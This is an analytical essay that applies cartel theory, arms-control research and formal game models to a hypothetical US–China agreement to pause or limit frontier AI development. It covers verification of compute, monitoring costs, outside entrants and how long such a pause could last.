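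The firms could wait for evidence to build up before acting on it, but each would adjust its behaviour in the meantime. A price war looks unlikely after a run of good figures, so cheating looks safe. After a run of bad figures, each firm hopes the other will cut output to prevent a war. Fines don't solve the problem because the firms can't tell from the price which of them cheated. The lysine cartel failed when it monitored only the price, and did better once it collected each company's sales every month.

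At least one of the three conditions would not hold for the restraint club, because inspectors would examine each country separately. Some of the most important news would also be sudden, such as a defection or the discovery of a hidden site. Sannikov and Skrzypacz cite earlier research in which sudden bad news makes limited cooperation possible even when players act quickly. Gradual signs, such as electricity use or the quality of published models, are closer to the case in which cooperation fails. A yearly review would make those signs more informative, but would come too late if the response window were only six months.

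### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. It assumes that a cheating government would have ample resources and would try hard to deceive inspectors.

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, all with existing technology. Servers around the world could also confirm a future chip's location by timing its responses, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake them. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

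Finding out what declared chips are doing is harder. Electricity use shows how heavily they are being used, but is probably a poor guide to the type of work if a government wants to disguise it. A data centre could instead keep a record of every task, and inspectors could rerun a sample on computers that both countries trust. The aim would be to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a forbidden training run.

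Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 95% of that time, about 44 million chip-hours remain unexplained. If a forbidden run needs 60 million, the country has shown that it did not use these chips for one. But if its researchers find a method that needs only 30 million, the same records no longer rule one out. Better algorithms leave no physical trace, and inspectors who don't know about an improvement will set the threshold too high. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the main difficulties of verification.

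They consider limiting the connections between chips more promising. Inspectors might let a group of 128 chips exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many groups. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help with almost any limit, including a limit on research that leaves no trace in a data centre's records.

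When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, most of these methods still needed years of development, but they thought that governments with enough political will could verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice. Giving inspectors more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but it also lets them see more than they need to.

### When inspection gives away too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this side effect of inspection is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating. But it also reveals information that would help the monitoring state in a war or an arms race, and if it reveals too much, that state would rather use the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes that much transparency, no agreement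 is possible.

In the example with 5% false alarms, the minimum detection rate is 21%. If the most intrusive inspections that a government could safely accept would catch only 15% of cheats, no level of inspection would work. Coe and Vaynman's basic model leaves out false alarms, but they note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain.

If monitoring revealed only whether states were complying, some level of monitoring would always be enough to support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state could respond to a rival's secret buildup as soon as it would have without a deal, so signing would not leave it worse off militarily. Coe and Vaynman conclude that uncertainty about cheating alone cannot explain why arms control is rare, because states could remove the uncertainty by opening up to inspectors. States don't do so because inspectors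 would also learn things unrelated to compliance.

Iraq is their clearest case. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the inspections would also have shown it how he protected himself. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. In Green and Porter's terms, the 2003 war followed a false sign of cheating.

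Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. Checking armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that they would discover how weak its defences were. Aircraft posed a further problem because a factory that made civil planes could quickly switch to bombers. A large data centre combines features of both cases. It is hard to hide, like a battleship, but an outsider cannot easily tell what it is producing.

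Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements almost never emerged where military and civilian versions were hard to tell apart and the technology was widely used. Drones and cyber weapons fall into this "dead zone". AI seems to belong there too, since banks, laboratories and armies can use the same chips, and an inspector who checks what the chips are computing may also see their users' secrets.

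The restraint club would partly avoid this problem because it would limit all frontier AI, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not need to distinguish a military training run from a civilian one if both were forbidden above a certain size. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to make armies easier to monitor. They note that such a ban is workable only if it does not give up too many civilian benefits. That condition is much less certain to hold for frontier AI than for a purely military technology.

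Another solution is to design inspections that reveal less. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, both rejected inspections at any time and place. The Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Scher and Thiergart describe similar devices for AI. A secure processor attached to a chip could check whether the contents of the chip's memory matched the declared task, without showing them to inspectors. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Protected areas inside a chip could also run tests approved by both countries, so that either country could measure the abilities of the other's model without obtaining a copy.

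Real cartels have also hidden some of their data from their own members. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) reports that one group of graphite producers passed round a calculator into which each firm secretly entered its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. The paper shows that such secrecy can make collusion more stable when each firm has agreed to stay in its home market, because a firm that knows less about a rival's market is less able to choose the best moment to enter it. Similarly, if one government knew exactly when the other's research was struggling, it would know when cheating was likely to gain the most. This gives both governments a reason to prefer checks that reveal only whether the other has complied.

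These devices would have to withstand attack by the government they monitor, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough. Both governments would also have to trust whoever built the devices, and each would have good reason to suspect a secure processor designed in the other's country. Neutral inspectors might not be more acceptable, since the CIA reportedly used UN inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. Limits on the connections between chips may therefore be easier to agree on. Inspectors could check these limits without seeing any code, although they would still need regular access to the buildings.

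## Theory: how outsiders undermine the agreement

Even the most thorough inspections cover only the two members, so a third country could undermine the agreement by training a frontier system, even if neither member cheated. Price cartels have the same weakness, because firms outside the cartel can sell at the high price created by the members' restraint.

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) introduced the usual way to analyse how outsiders affect a cartel's stability. In the paper's model, some firms in an industry form a cartel and set the price, and the others sell as much as they profitably can at that price. Outsiders always earn more than members, because they get the same price without limiting their sales. A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn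 more by joining.

In a small industry, a firm can lose by leaving a cartel because its departure lowers the price noticeably. With the demand and costs in d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, four firms would each earn 100 if they all competed. If three of them form a cartel, each member earns 116 and the outsider earns 135. A member that left would earn only 114, and the outsider would earn 133 if it joined, so no firm gains by switching and the cartel is stable. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has a stable cartel. In their example, the stable cartel has three members whether the industry has four firms or a hundred, but with a hundred firms it barely affects the price.

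Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied the same problem for treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. Building on his work, the later paper *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement* defines a treaty as stable if no signatory wants to leave and no other country wants to join, given what the rest have decided. In both of Barrett's models, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. An agreement between only the US and China therefore makes sense only while very few countries could build frontier AI.

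The definitions fit the club imperfectly. A member that leaves openly ends the agreement and gets 1 a year instead of 3, so the club is internally stable against open departure, and the danger comes from secret cheating. External stability can also be misleading, because an outsider may stay out while it catches up. In the price model, such an outsider does limited harm because its costs rise as it produces more and no new firms can appear. In AI, an outsider could overtake the members, so the club also needs to ensure that no outsider can profitably reach the frontier.

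### Why restraint attracts outsiders

A price cartel's restraint raises the price that outsiders can charge, while restraint in AI makes the frontier easier for them to reach. If a developer needed five years to match today's best system and the members kept advancing, it would still be about five years behind when it got there. If the members had stopped, it would have caught up and could then move ahead. A fixed target also makes the investment less risky, because the developer knows what it has to build.

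Suppose an outsider trails the members by the progress they make in two years at full speed, and advances at 80% of that speed. If the members race, the gap grows over five years to three years of full-speed progress. If they slow to half speed, the outsider catches up in just under seven years. If they stop completely, it catches up in two and a half years.

However, the outsider's speed may depend on the members' progress. Followers save time by copying published methods and by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Once the members stop advancing, they produce little new to copy, so an outsider might reach the limit quickly but move past it slowly. If its speed on its own were only 30% of the members' old speed, it would need more than three years to go as far past the limit as the members would have gone in one, which would give them some time to respond.

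### A third member or an excluded follower

If an outsider does catch up, the members can admit it or leave it outside. Admission strengthens everyone's incentive to cheat. In the standard price-setting model, n firms share a profit of π each period, so each gets π/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole π once and earns nothing afterwards. It complies if

(π/n)/(1−δ) ≥ π,

which simplifies to

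δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The critical discount factor is therefore 1/2 with two firms, 2/3 with three and 3/4 with four. As Ivaldi and colleagues explain, a firm that cheats in a larger cartel can take more from its partners and has a smaller share of its own to lose. They add that larger groups probably find it harder to agree on terms, though they know of little research on this.

A patient government could still pass this test in a fairly large club. At a δ of 0.9, it would comply in a club of up to ten equal members if the others discovered cheating within a year. The number of members matters much more when detection is slow. The longest detection delay at which the same government would still comply falls from six years with two members to three years with three and two years with four.

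An excluded follower undermines the agreement by making the members less safe and less secure in their lead, which lowers C, the payoff from complying. The table shows how the critical discount factor rises as C falls, with D fixed at 5 and P at 1.

| Payoff from complying (C) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

At a δ of 0.9, the agreement fails once C drops below 1.4. Complying would still be better than racing at that point, but not by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating.

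This result assumes that D and P stay the same. If the follower lowered all three payoffs by 1, the critical discount factor would remain at 0.5. A follower weakens the agreement only if it hurts members more when they hold back than when they race. That seems likely, because a race would probably leave the follower behind again. Leaving it behind might even make racing more attractive. If that raised P to 1.5, the critical discount factor at a C of 2 would be 0.86 instead of 0.75.

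### Why expected entry causes an early break

The agreement can fail before the follower arrives. Suppose both members know that a follower will reach their level in exactly eight years and lower C to 1.2. At a δ of 0.9, the agreement will then fail and both will race. A member that cheats in the last year before the arrival gains 2 and loses nothing, since the race will start anyway. Both therefore cheat in that year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement fails from the first year, as a treaty with a fixed term would. If the follower lowered C only to 2, the agreement would hold both before and after its arrival.

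The agreement is more stable when members don't know when an outsider will arrive. If the arrival would end the agreement but has the same chance each year, members with a δ of 0.9 comply as long as that chance is below about 44%. But if they can predict the year in which the chance will exceed 44%, that year becomes a known end date and the agreement unravels, so good intelligence about an outsider could shorten the agreement.

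Ivaldi and colleagues also calculate the effect of temporary entry. If a newcomer appears for a single period with probability µ and drives the price down to cost, the critical discount factor is 1/(2−µ), which is 0.56 when µ is 0.2 and 0.67 when µ is 0.5. The newcomer reduces future profits whether or not anyone has cheated, so a cheat has less to lose. An outside innovator that permanently replaces both firms raises the threshold further, by the same amount as an innovation that lets one of the two firms drive out the other.

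Punishing a cheater can also delay a newcomer's entry, which weakens the punishment. *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* (Vasconcelos, 2008) models two firms in a growing market that a third will eventually enter. Suppose each firm earns 12.5 when two collude, 11.1 when two compete, 8.3 when three collude and 6.3 when three compete. If one of the original firms cheats and competition follows, the third firm can expect 6.3 instead of 8.3, so it enters later. During that delay, each original firm earns 11.1, which is more than the 8.3 it would have earned by colluding with the newcomer. Because the punishment is weak at first, the two firms may be unable to collude before the third enters, even though all three could collude afterwards. Very fast growth removes the problem, because distant profits from collusion then count for more.

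A US–China agreement to limit frontier AI faces a similar problem if resuming the race would keep outsiders behind. The threat to resume it would then deter cheating less, because the country that cheated would gain something from the renewed race.

Mason and Phillips (2016), in *Imminent Entry and the Transition to Multimarket Rivalry in a Laboratory Setting*, tested how the threat of entry affected students playing for money. Pairs of players repeatedly chose how much to produce. Together they would produce 30 units if they colluded fully and 40 if each considered only their own profit. Pairs that faced no threat of entry averaged 35.5, which is 4.5 units below the level without collusion. Pairs that knew a third player had a one-in-three chance of joining after round 25 averaged about 38 before that round, so the threat eliminated more than half of that reduction.

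In sessions where the potential entrant was already playing in another market, the pairs that escaped entry remained uncooperative afterwards, while in the other sessions they went back to normal. The stakes averaged about $25 a player, so we can infer little about governments from the size of the effect, but its direction agrees with the theory. French mobile operators may have behaved similarly. Bourreau, Sun and Verboven, in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands and Tacit Collusion*, conclude that the three established companies had jointly held back from launching cheap brands until a low-cost entrant made that restraint harder to sustain.

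Outsiders can help an agreement. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studies firms that can go bankrupt in a price war. Under some conditions, including no possibility of entry, patient firms fight from the start until at most one is left. The possibility of entry may make collusion easier, plausibly because the survivor would not have the market to itself for long. In the restraint club, likely competition from a third country would similarly lower W, the value of a decisive lead. If it cut W from 100 to 50, members with a δ of 0.9 would comply until the chance of gaining such a lead by cheating reached 44%, instead of 20%.

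### Ways to keep outsiders out

*Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007) summarises the classic theory of entry deterrence, which Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit developed in 1977 and 1980 respectively. In this theory, an established firm builds more capacity than it currently needs. Because it has already paid for the extra plant, it would gain by using it if a newcomer appeared, so its threat to flood the market is believable and the newcomer stays away.

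To discourage outsiders, a restraint club could keep large data centres in reserve and warn that it would resume frontier development if any outsider came close to catching up. But this reserve capacity would also let either member cheat faster, leaving the other less time to notice.

Firms can also charge a low price to convince newcomers that the market is unprofitable, which economists call limit pricing. *Entry Deterrence, Concentration, and Merger Policy* (Das Varma and De Stefano, 2022) lists it among several common ways to deter entry, along with filling the market with product varieties and lobbying for rules that hinder newcomers. The members of a restraint club could sell access to their existing systems so cheaply that a rival developer could not recover its costs. That might discourage a company, but a government that wanted its own system for military reasons would care much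 less about the price.

Control of an essential input can keep outsiders out whatever their motives. In the simplest case in Dana and Spier, a single firm controls all distribution, and a newcomer that cannot reach customers without that firm never enters. Advanced chips could play this role in AI. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls as methods improve. If it halved every year, an outsider with an eighth of the necessary compute would have enough after three years. The members would therefore have to keep tightening the controls even if the capability limit they were protecting never changed.

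The members' remaining option is to threaten outsiders. According to Vasconcelos, Joseph Harrington showed in 1989 that firms can make entry unprofitable by punishing a newcomer as harshly as they would a member that cheated. Vasconcelos doubts that real cartels would do this often, partly because the victim could report them to the competition authorities. Two governments would not have that worry, and the United States and the Soviet Union both pressured countries that sought nuclear weapons. But sanctions that stop one outsider may accomplish little if the members then tolerate the next. In *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, Shalem, Spiegel and Stahl (2011) find that driving out a weak rival is an equilibrium strategy for a dominant firm only if it also commits to deterring all later entrants.

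Technology leaders normally keep newcomers out by continuing to advance, and all of these methods have to replace that barrier. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that new capacity is worth more to an established monopolist than to a newcomer, because the monopolist is also protecting its existing profits. This gives the monopolist a reason to develop it first. The members of a restraint club would have the same reason but would have promised not to act on it.

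Creane and Miyagiwa (2009), in *Forgoing invention to deter entry*, show a partial exception, in which a monopolist may refuse a better technology, even a free one, to keep a newcomer out. This happens when each technology has its own production risks. If both firms use the old method, the same problems tend to affect them at the same time, so the newcomer rarely profits from the monopolist's failures. The result holds only when the cost of entry is neither very high nor very low. It seems unlikely to apply to AI, where an outsider could profit by exceeding the members' limit.

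### Who pays for keeping outsiders out

Deterrence is a public good for the members, because each member benefits whether or not it contributed. Each may therefore contribute too little, hoping that the other will do the work. Whether this happens depends on what deterrence involves.

Gilbert and Vives (1986), in *Entry Deterrence and the Free Rider Problem*, found that established firms do not free-ride on each other in a market where they deter entry by producing more. As Kovenock and Roy (2005) explain in *Free riding in noncooperative entry deterrence with differentiated products*, the firms together must produce a certain total to keep a newcomer out, and that total fixes the price. Each firm then wants to supply as much of the total as possible, since every unit it sells earns a profit. The firms may even keep a newcomer out when all of them would earn more by letting it in. If their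 products differ enough, however, a firm that expands lowers its own price more than the other firm's, so it would rather let the other firm expand. The firms can then let a newcomer in even though all of them would be better off in another equilibrium, in which they keep it out.

Suppose a follower would lower C from 3 to 2, so keeping it out is worth 1 a year to each member. Suppose also that keeping it out costs 1.5 a year in total. If each member expects the other to pay 0.75, both pay, because losing 0.75 is better than losing 1. If each expects the other to pay nothing, neither pays, because neither would pay the whole 1.5 to avoid losing 1. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the members need to agree on how to divide the cost.

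Even that may not be enough if nobody knows how much deterrence is needed. Waldman (1987), in *Noncooperative Entry Deterrence, Uncertainty, and the Free Rider Problem*, showed that such uncertainty can lead to underinvestment in deterrence. Suppose the follower will certainly arrive unless the members act, and that each payment of 0.35 halves its chance of arriving. The first payment reduces the chance by 50 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to each member, so one of them would make it alone. The second reduces it by another 25 points, which is worth only 0.25 to each member, so neither would make it alone. They stop at a 50% chance of entry, although both would be better off splitting the second payment and reducing the chance to 25%.

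Waldman also found that uncertainty makes no difference in Gilbert and Vives's market, where deterrence is profitable in itself. Most of what the restraint club would have to do seems unprofitable in itself. A country that withholds chips gives up sales, and one that imposes sanctions loses trade and goodwill. Nobody can say in advance how much pressure would stop a determined government. Underinvestment in deterrence is therefore the more likely problem, except where deterrence benefits the member that undertakes it, as it might if one member sold AI services cheaply and won foreign customers from the other.

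Das Varma and De Stefano point out that firms would risk prosecution if they wrote the division of costs into their agreement, but two governments can do this. Each government would then have to check the other's efforts against outsiders as well as its training runs. American companies would also lose more sales than Chinese ones from a chip embargo, because they design most of the advanced chips that outsiders want, so the United States might ask China for something in return.

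### Excluding or admitting newcomers

Admitting an outsider avoids the burden of excluding it but divides the benefits among more members. Suppose the members still get a total of 6 a year when all comply. With three equal members, each gets 2 and the critical discount factor is 0.75, assuming that D and P do not change. The threshold is the same when an excluded follower lowers C to 2. If exclusion works and reduces each original member's benefit by less than 1 a year, the original members would do better to exclude the outsider than to admit it.

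They could also admit the newcomer gradually. *Sustainable collusion in oligopoly with free entry* (Friedman and Thisse, 1994) proposes a form of collusion in which a newcomer at first earns only slightly more than it would from open competition. Its share then grows until it becomes a full partner. Suppose a new member of the restraint club gets 1 a year for three years and 2 a year after that. At a δ of 0.9, this is worth 17.3 to it, while cheating at the start would be worth 14, so it complies. The original members get 2.5 each a year during the first three years. The waiting period also makes becoming a contender less rewarding, since full membership from the start would be worth 20.

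Generous terms attract more newcomers. Vasconcelos quotes the economist Massimo Motta's warning that once one entrant has received a share of the profits, others will follow until collusion becomes impossible. An outsider might start an expensive AI programme just to get the members to pay it to stop. In 1988 Eric Rasmusen analysed a similar strategy, in which a firm enters a market hoping that the established firm will buy it. He argued that this is less likely to work when there are several established firms, since each would prefer another to pay for the purchase.

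Dana and Spier reach the opposite conclusion for a newcomer that cannot sell to customers itself. In their model, two firms control all distribution, and the newcomer sells its output to whichever bids more. Each firm is willing to pay the full market price because if it refuses to buy, the other will, and the price will fall anyway. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 40 to make. Without the newcomer, each established firm sells 20 units at 60 and earns 400. A newcomer that makes 10 more units lowers the price to 50 and halves each firm's profit to 200. The two firms could have prevented this if both had refused to buy.

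In Hollywood, for example, the studios declined to finance the film *Hustle & Flow*, but after its makers produced it independently, Paramount won a bidding war by paying $16 million for a package that included it.

The United States and China might compete in this way for a third country with a strong laboratory or a useful chip industry. Each might prefer that the country stay out of frontier AI, but if it had already built something valuable, each would fear that the other would gain control of it. They could then offer the country chips, money or protection, and so reward the entry they had agreed to prevent.

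In Dana and Spier's model, both established firms would be better off if just one had promised in advance not to buy. A one-sided promise would be much riskier for a state, because the other member could take over the laboratory and use it to get ahead. Both members of the restraint club would therefore need to promise not to acquire or sponsor an outsider's frontier work, and each would need to be able to check the other's compliance in countries neither governs.

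## Formal models of agreements to limit AI

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a country that stops advancing will stay ahead of one that continues, which cartel theory offers no way to do. Gan uses this calculation to estimate how long two countries, a leader and a follower, could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. Gan then uses the model to test Plan A, a detailed proposal for such a pause between the United States and China, and takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the plan.

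### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In Gan's model, the follower's own research adds an amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion, the spread of methods and results from the leader, also closes a share *k* of the remaining gap each month. When the gap is *G*, the follower therefore advances by *a* + *kG* per month.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at this speed. Starting from G₀, the gap after t months is

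G(t) = (G₀ + a/k)e^(−kt) − a/k.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + kG₀/a)/k.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and was keeping pace until the leader halted. Without diffusion, it would catch up in six months. If diffusion had supplied 80% of its progress, it would need twelve months, because there is less to copy as the gap closes and it must rely more on its own slow research. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests if its rival mostly copies.

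Nobody has measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Gan inferred the share from the AI Futures Project's guesses that the follower trails by four to eight months and would need about twelve months to catch up. The implied share is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. It would stay ahead as long as it advanced at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in Gan's main scenario runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. But the gap would still narrow, leaving the leader less time to react if the follower later broke an agreement.

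### What monitoring must achieve and what it can cost

Gan then adds a game in which each country decides once whether to pause or to advance in secret. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The two share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a country that cheats successfully gets all of it. Each payoff is the value of the outcome multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, minus the cost of developing AI (0.8) or of pausing (0.2).

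| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the other doesn't respond (D) | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (P) | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Monitoring under the agreement detects a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. A finding helps the victim only if it comes within the victim's response window of w months. For the leader, the window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. Gan initially sets this restart time at zero. For the follower, Gan assumes a window of twelve months.

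A cheat that the monitors catch in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0, while one that they miss gets 3.2. The chance of missing it is e^(−mw), so a country does at least as well by complying if

C ≥ e^(−mw)D + (1 − e^(−mw))P.

The chance of timely detection must therefore be at least (D−C)/(D−P), which is 0.7/2.2, or 32%. This is the same fraction as the critical discount factor in a repeated game. Gan's countries play only one round, so the risk of getting caught in time, rather than concern for later rounds, has to deter them from cheating.

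Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a loss larger than its gain from having an agreement instead of a race, which is C−P, or 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. To detect 32% of cheating in time, m times the response window, w, must be 0.383. The critical window is therefore 0.383 ÷ (1.5/27), or 6.89 months. If the countries have less time than that to respond, enough monitoring to deter cheating would lower their payoffs by more than the agreement is worth.

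When the pause begins, the leader has twelve months to respond. Deterrence then requires a detection rate of 0.032 per month, at which a secret programme would go undiscovered for 31 months on average. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still well above the 1.0 from racing.

This protection is weak, because a government that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or because it valued control more than Gan assumes, would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month and lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

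### Why the response window shrinks

While both countries comply, neither advances and the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so a secret programme that starts a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch up through such a programme.

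| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter it | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would be better off racing than paying for the monitoring. An intelligence agency that tracked only the visible gap in capability would see no change.

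A detection standard that suits the start of the pause can therefore become useless later. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation are fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later, when the follower can catch up in 8.6 months. Gan suggests a standard that tightens over time or an earlier end to the pause. The model also implies that the window would stop shrinking if both countries stopped adding compute, which is a reason to limit chips as well as AI capabilities.

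| Change to the main scenario | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. Gan assumes a 36-month pause, so a cheater who started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

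In the scenario with matched safety research, the follower does as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. This cuts the risk of catastrophe when both comply from 10% to 6.8% and raises C to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will give up more to keep the agreement, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The requirement looks attractive because neither country loses any of its lead.

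The victim's threat to restart is credible in the game because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. Gan also tries the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a full 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time. The leader would then rather wait than race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough for the threat to work, but the agreement still fails at month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the threat works from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that it fails almost immediately.

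### Whether similar rivals cooperate more easily

Economists generally expect collusion to be easier between similar firms. In Compte, Jenny and Rey's duopoly, for instance, collusion is most stable when both firms have the same capacity. Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about compute. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. That is shorter than the critical window, so the agreement never starts at the baseline cost of monitoring. Halving that cost lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, but by Gan's formula the agreement would still last only about five months.

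Two countries with equal capability can reach an agreement only if winning takes more than merely getting ahead, since a country that cheats gets ahead at once. If the lead needed to win equals the progress a developer would make in its first twelve months at full speed, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if the first six months' progress is enough, the agreement never starts.

Gan's conclusion differs from that of cartel theory largely because, in Compte and colleagues' model, extra capacity helps the smaller firm both to cheat and to punish cheating. In Gan's model, a race splits control equally no matter how much compute each country has, and the follower always has twelve months to respond if the leader cheats. Extra compute therefore helps the follower cheat but does not help it punish cheating.

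Similar stakes still help the agreement last, as cartel theory would suggest. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race and the follower 45%, the follower would gain less from the agreement and be more tempted to cheat. The agreement would then end at month 10.8. With a 60–40 split, it would end at month 2.9.

American chip controls weaken the agreement in one theory, because they leave China less able to punish American cheating, and strengthen it in the other, because they give the United States more time to discover Chinese cheating. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its initial catch-up time. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, so a leader that wants more time could also guard its methods better. Neither theory measures both effects of the controls, so it is unclear whether they help or harm the agreement overall.

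### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and concedes that no evidence exists on how much governments value survival or control. The result that growing compute shortens the window is much more robust than the figure of month 18.9, because it follows from how the follower advances. It also holds if AI developed at full speed takes 36 months, rather than the main scenario's 18, to go from automating programming to surpassing top experts.

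The game covers a single round of decisions, so a country that cheats can't return to the agreement, and its victim can't punish it again later. Adding more rounds would probably make cooperation easier, since cheats would have more to lose, while adding false alarms would make it harder. Gan's monitors also report only the truth and reveal no secrets, so the model omits what Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

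A follower that overtakes a paused leader may not win. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day while the leader pauses for the full 36 months. The leader still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6, because the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead. The follower would therefore gain from cheating only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps militarily. If all that mattered were reaching the final level first, cheating by the leader would be the greater worry, and the assumption that the follower has twelve months to respond would matter more. If that response time also shrank as compute grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

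The benefits of pausing are also uncertain. If the first country to finish can end the danger for both, for instance with a defensive system, a 24-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99% to 79%.

### Paying the laggard with knowledge

The follower in Gan's model gets only restraint from the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a different bargain, in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares some of its discoveries. They took the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

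In their model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and might produce transformative AI, which ends the race. The state that gets there first gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Research also occasionally causes accidents that harm both states.

Under the pact, the leader passes on one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap stays constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, both race from then on. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

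Whether both sides keep the pact depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one worked example, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is just one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. If it is three or more, the leader has too little fear of a race to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The gap matters in this way when ordinary advances bring moderate benefits and transformative AI is far off and very valuable. If ordinary advances bring little benefit, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a laggard that far behind either accepts the pact or gives up on its own. If ordinary advances bring large benefits, no gap prevents a race.

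A higher cost of losing can make an agreement more likely by giving the leader a reason to share. When Stafford and Trager reduce this cost from 4 to 1 in the worked example, the laggard accepts the pact at any gap, but the leader always refuses to share because it is no longer worried enough about a race.

If the leader pays the laggard not to race, the agreement can fail. The leader keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, so the gap widens until the leader can safely stop paying. Both sides foresee this, so the agreement can unravel from the start, as a treaty with a fixed term can. Sharing knowledge can work where payment fails because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race.

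A payment of chips from the United States to China would have a similar effect, while tariff cuts would be more like money. But if both countries stopped advancing, the gap would not widen, so payments in money might work better than they do in this model.

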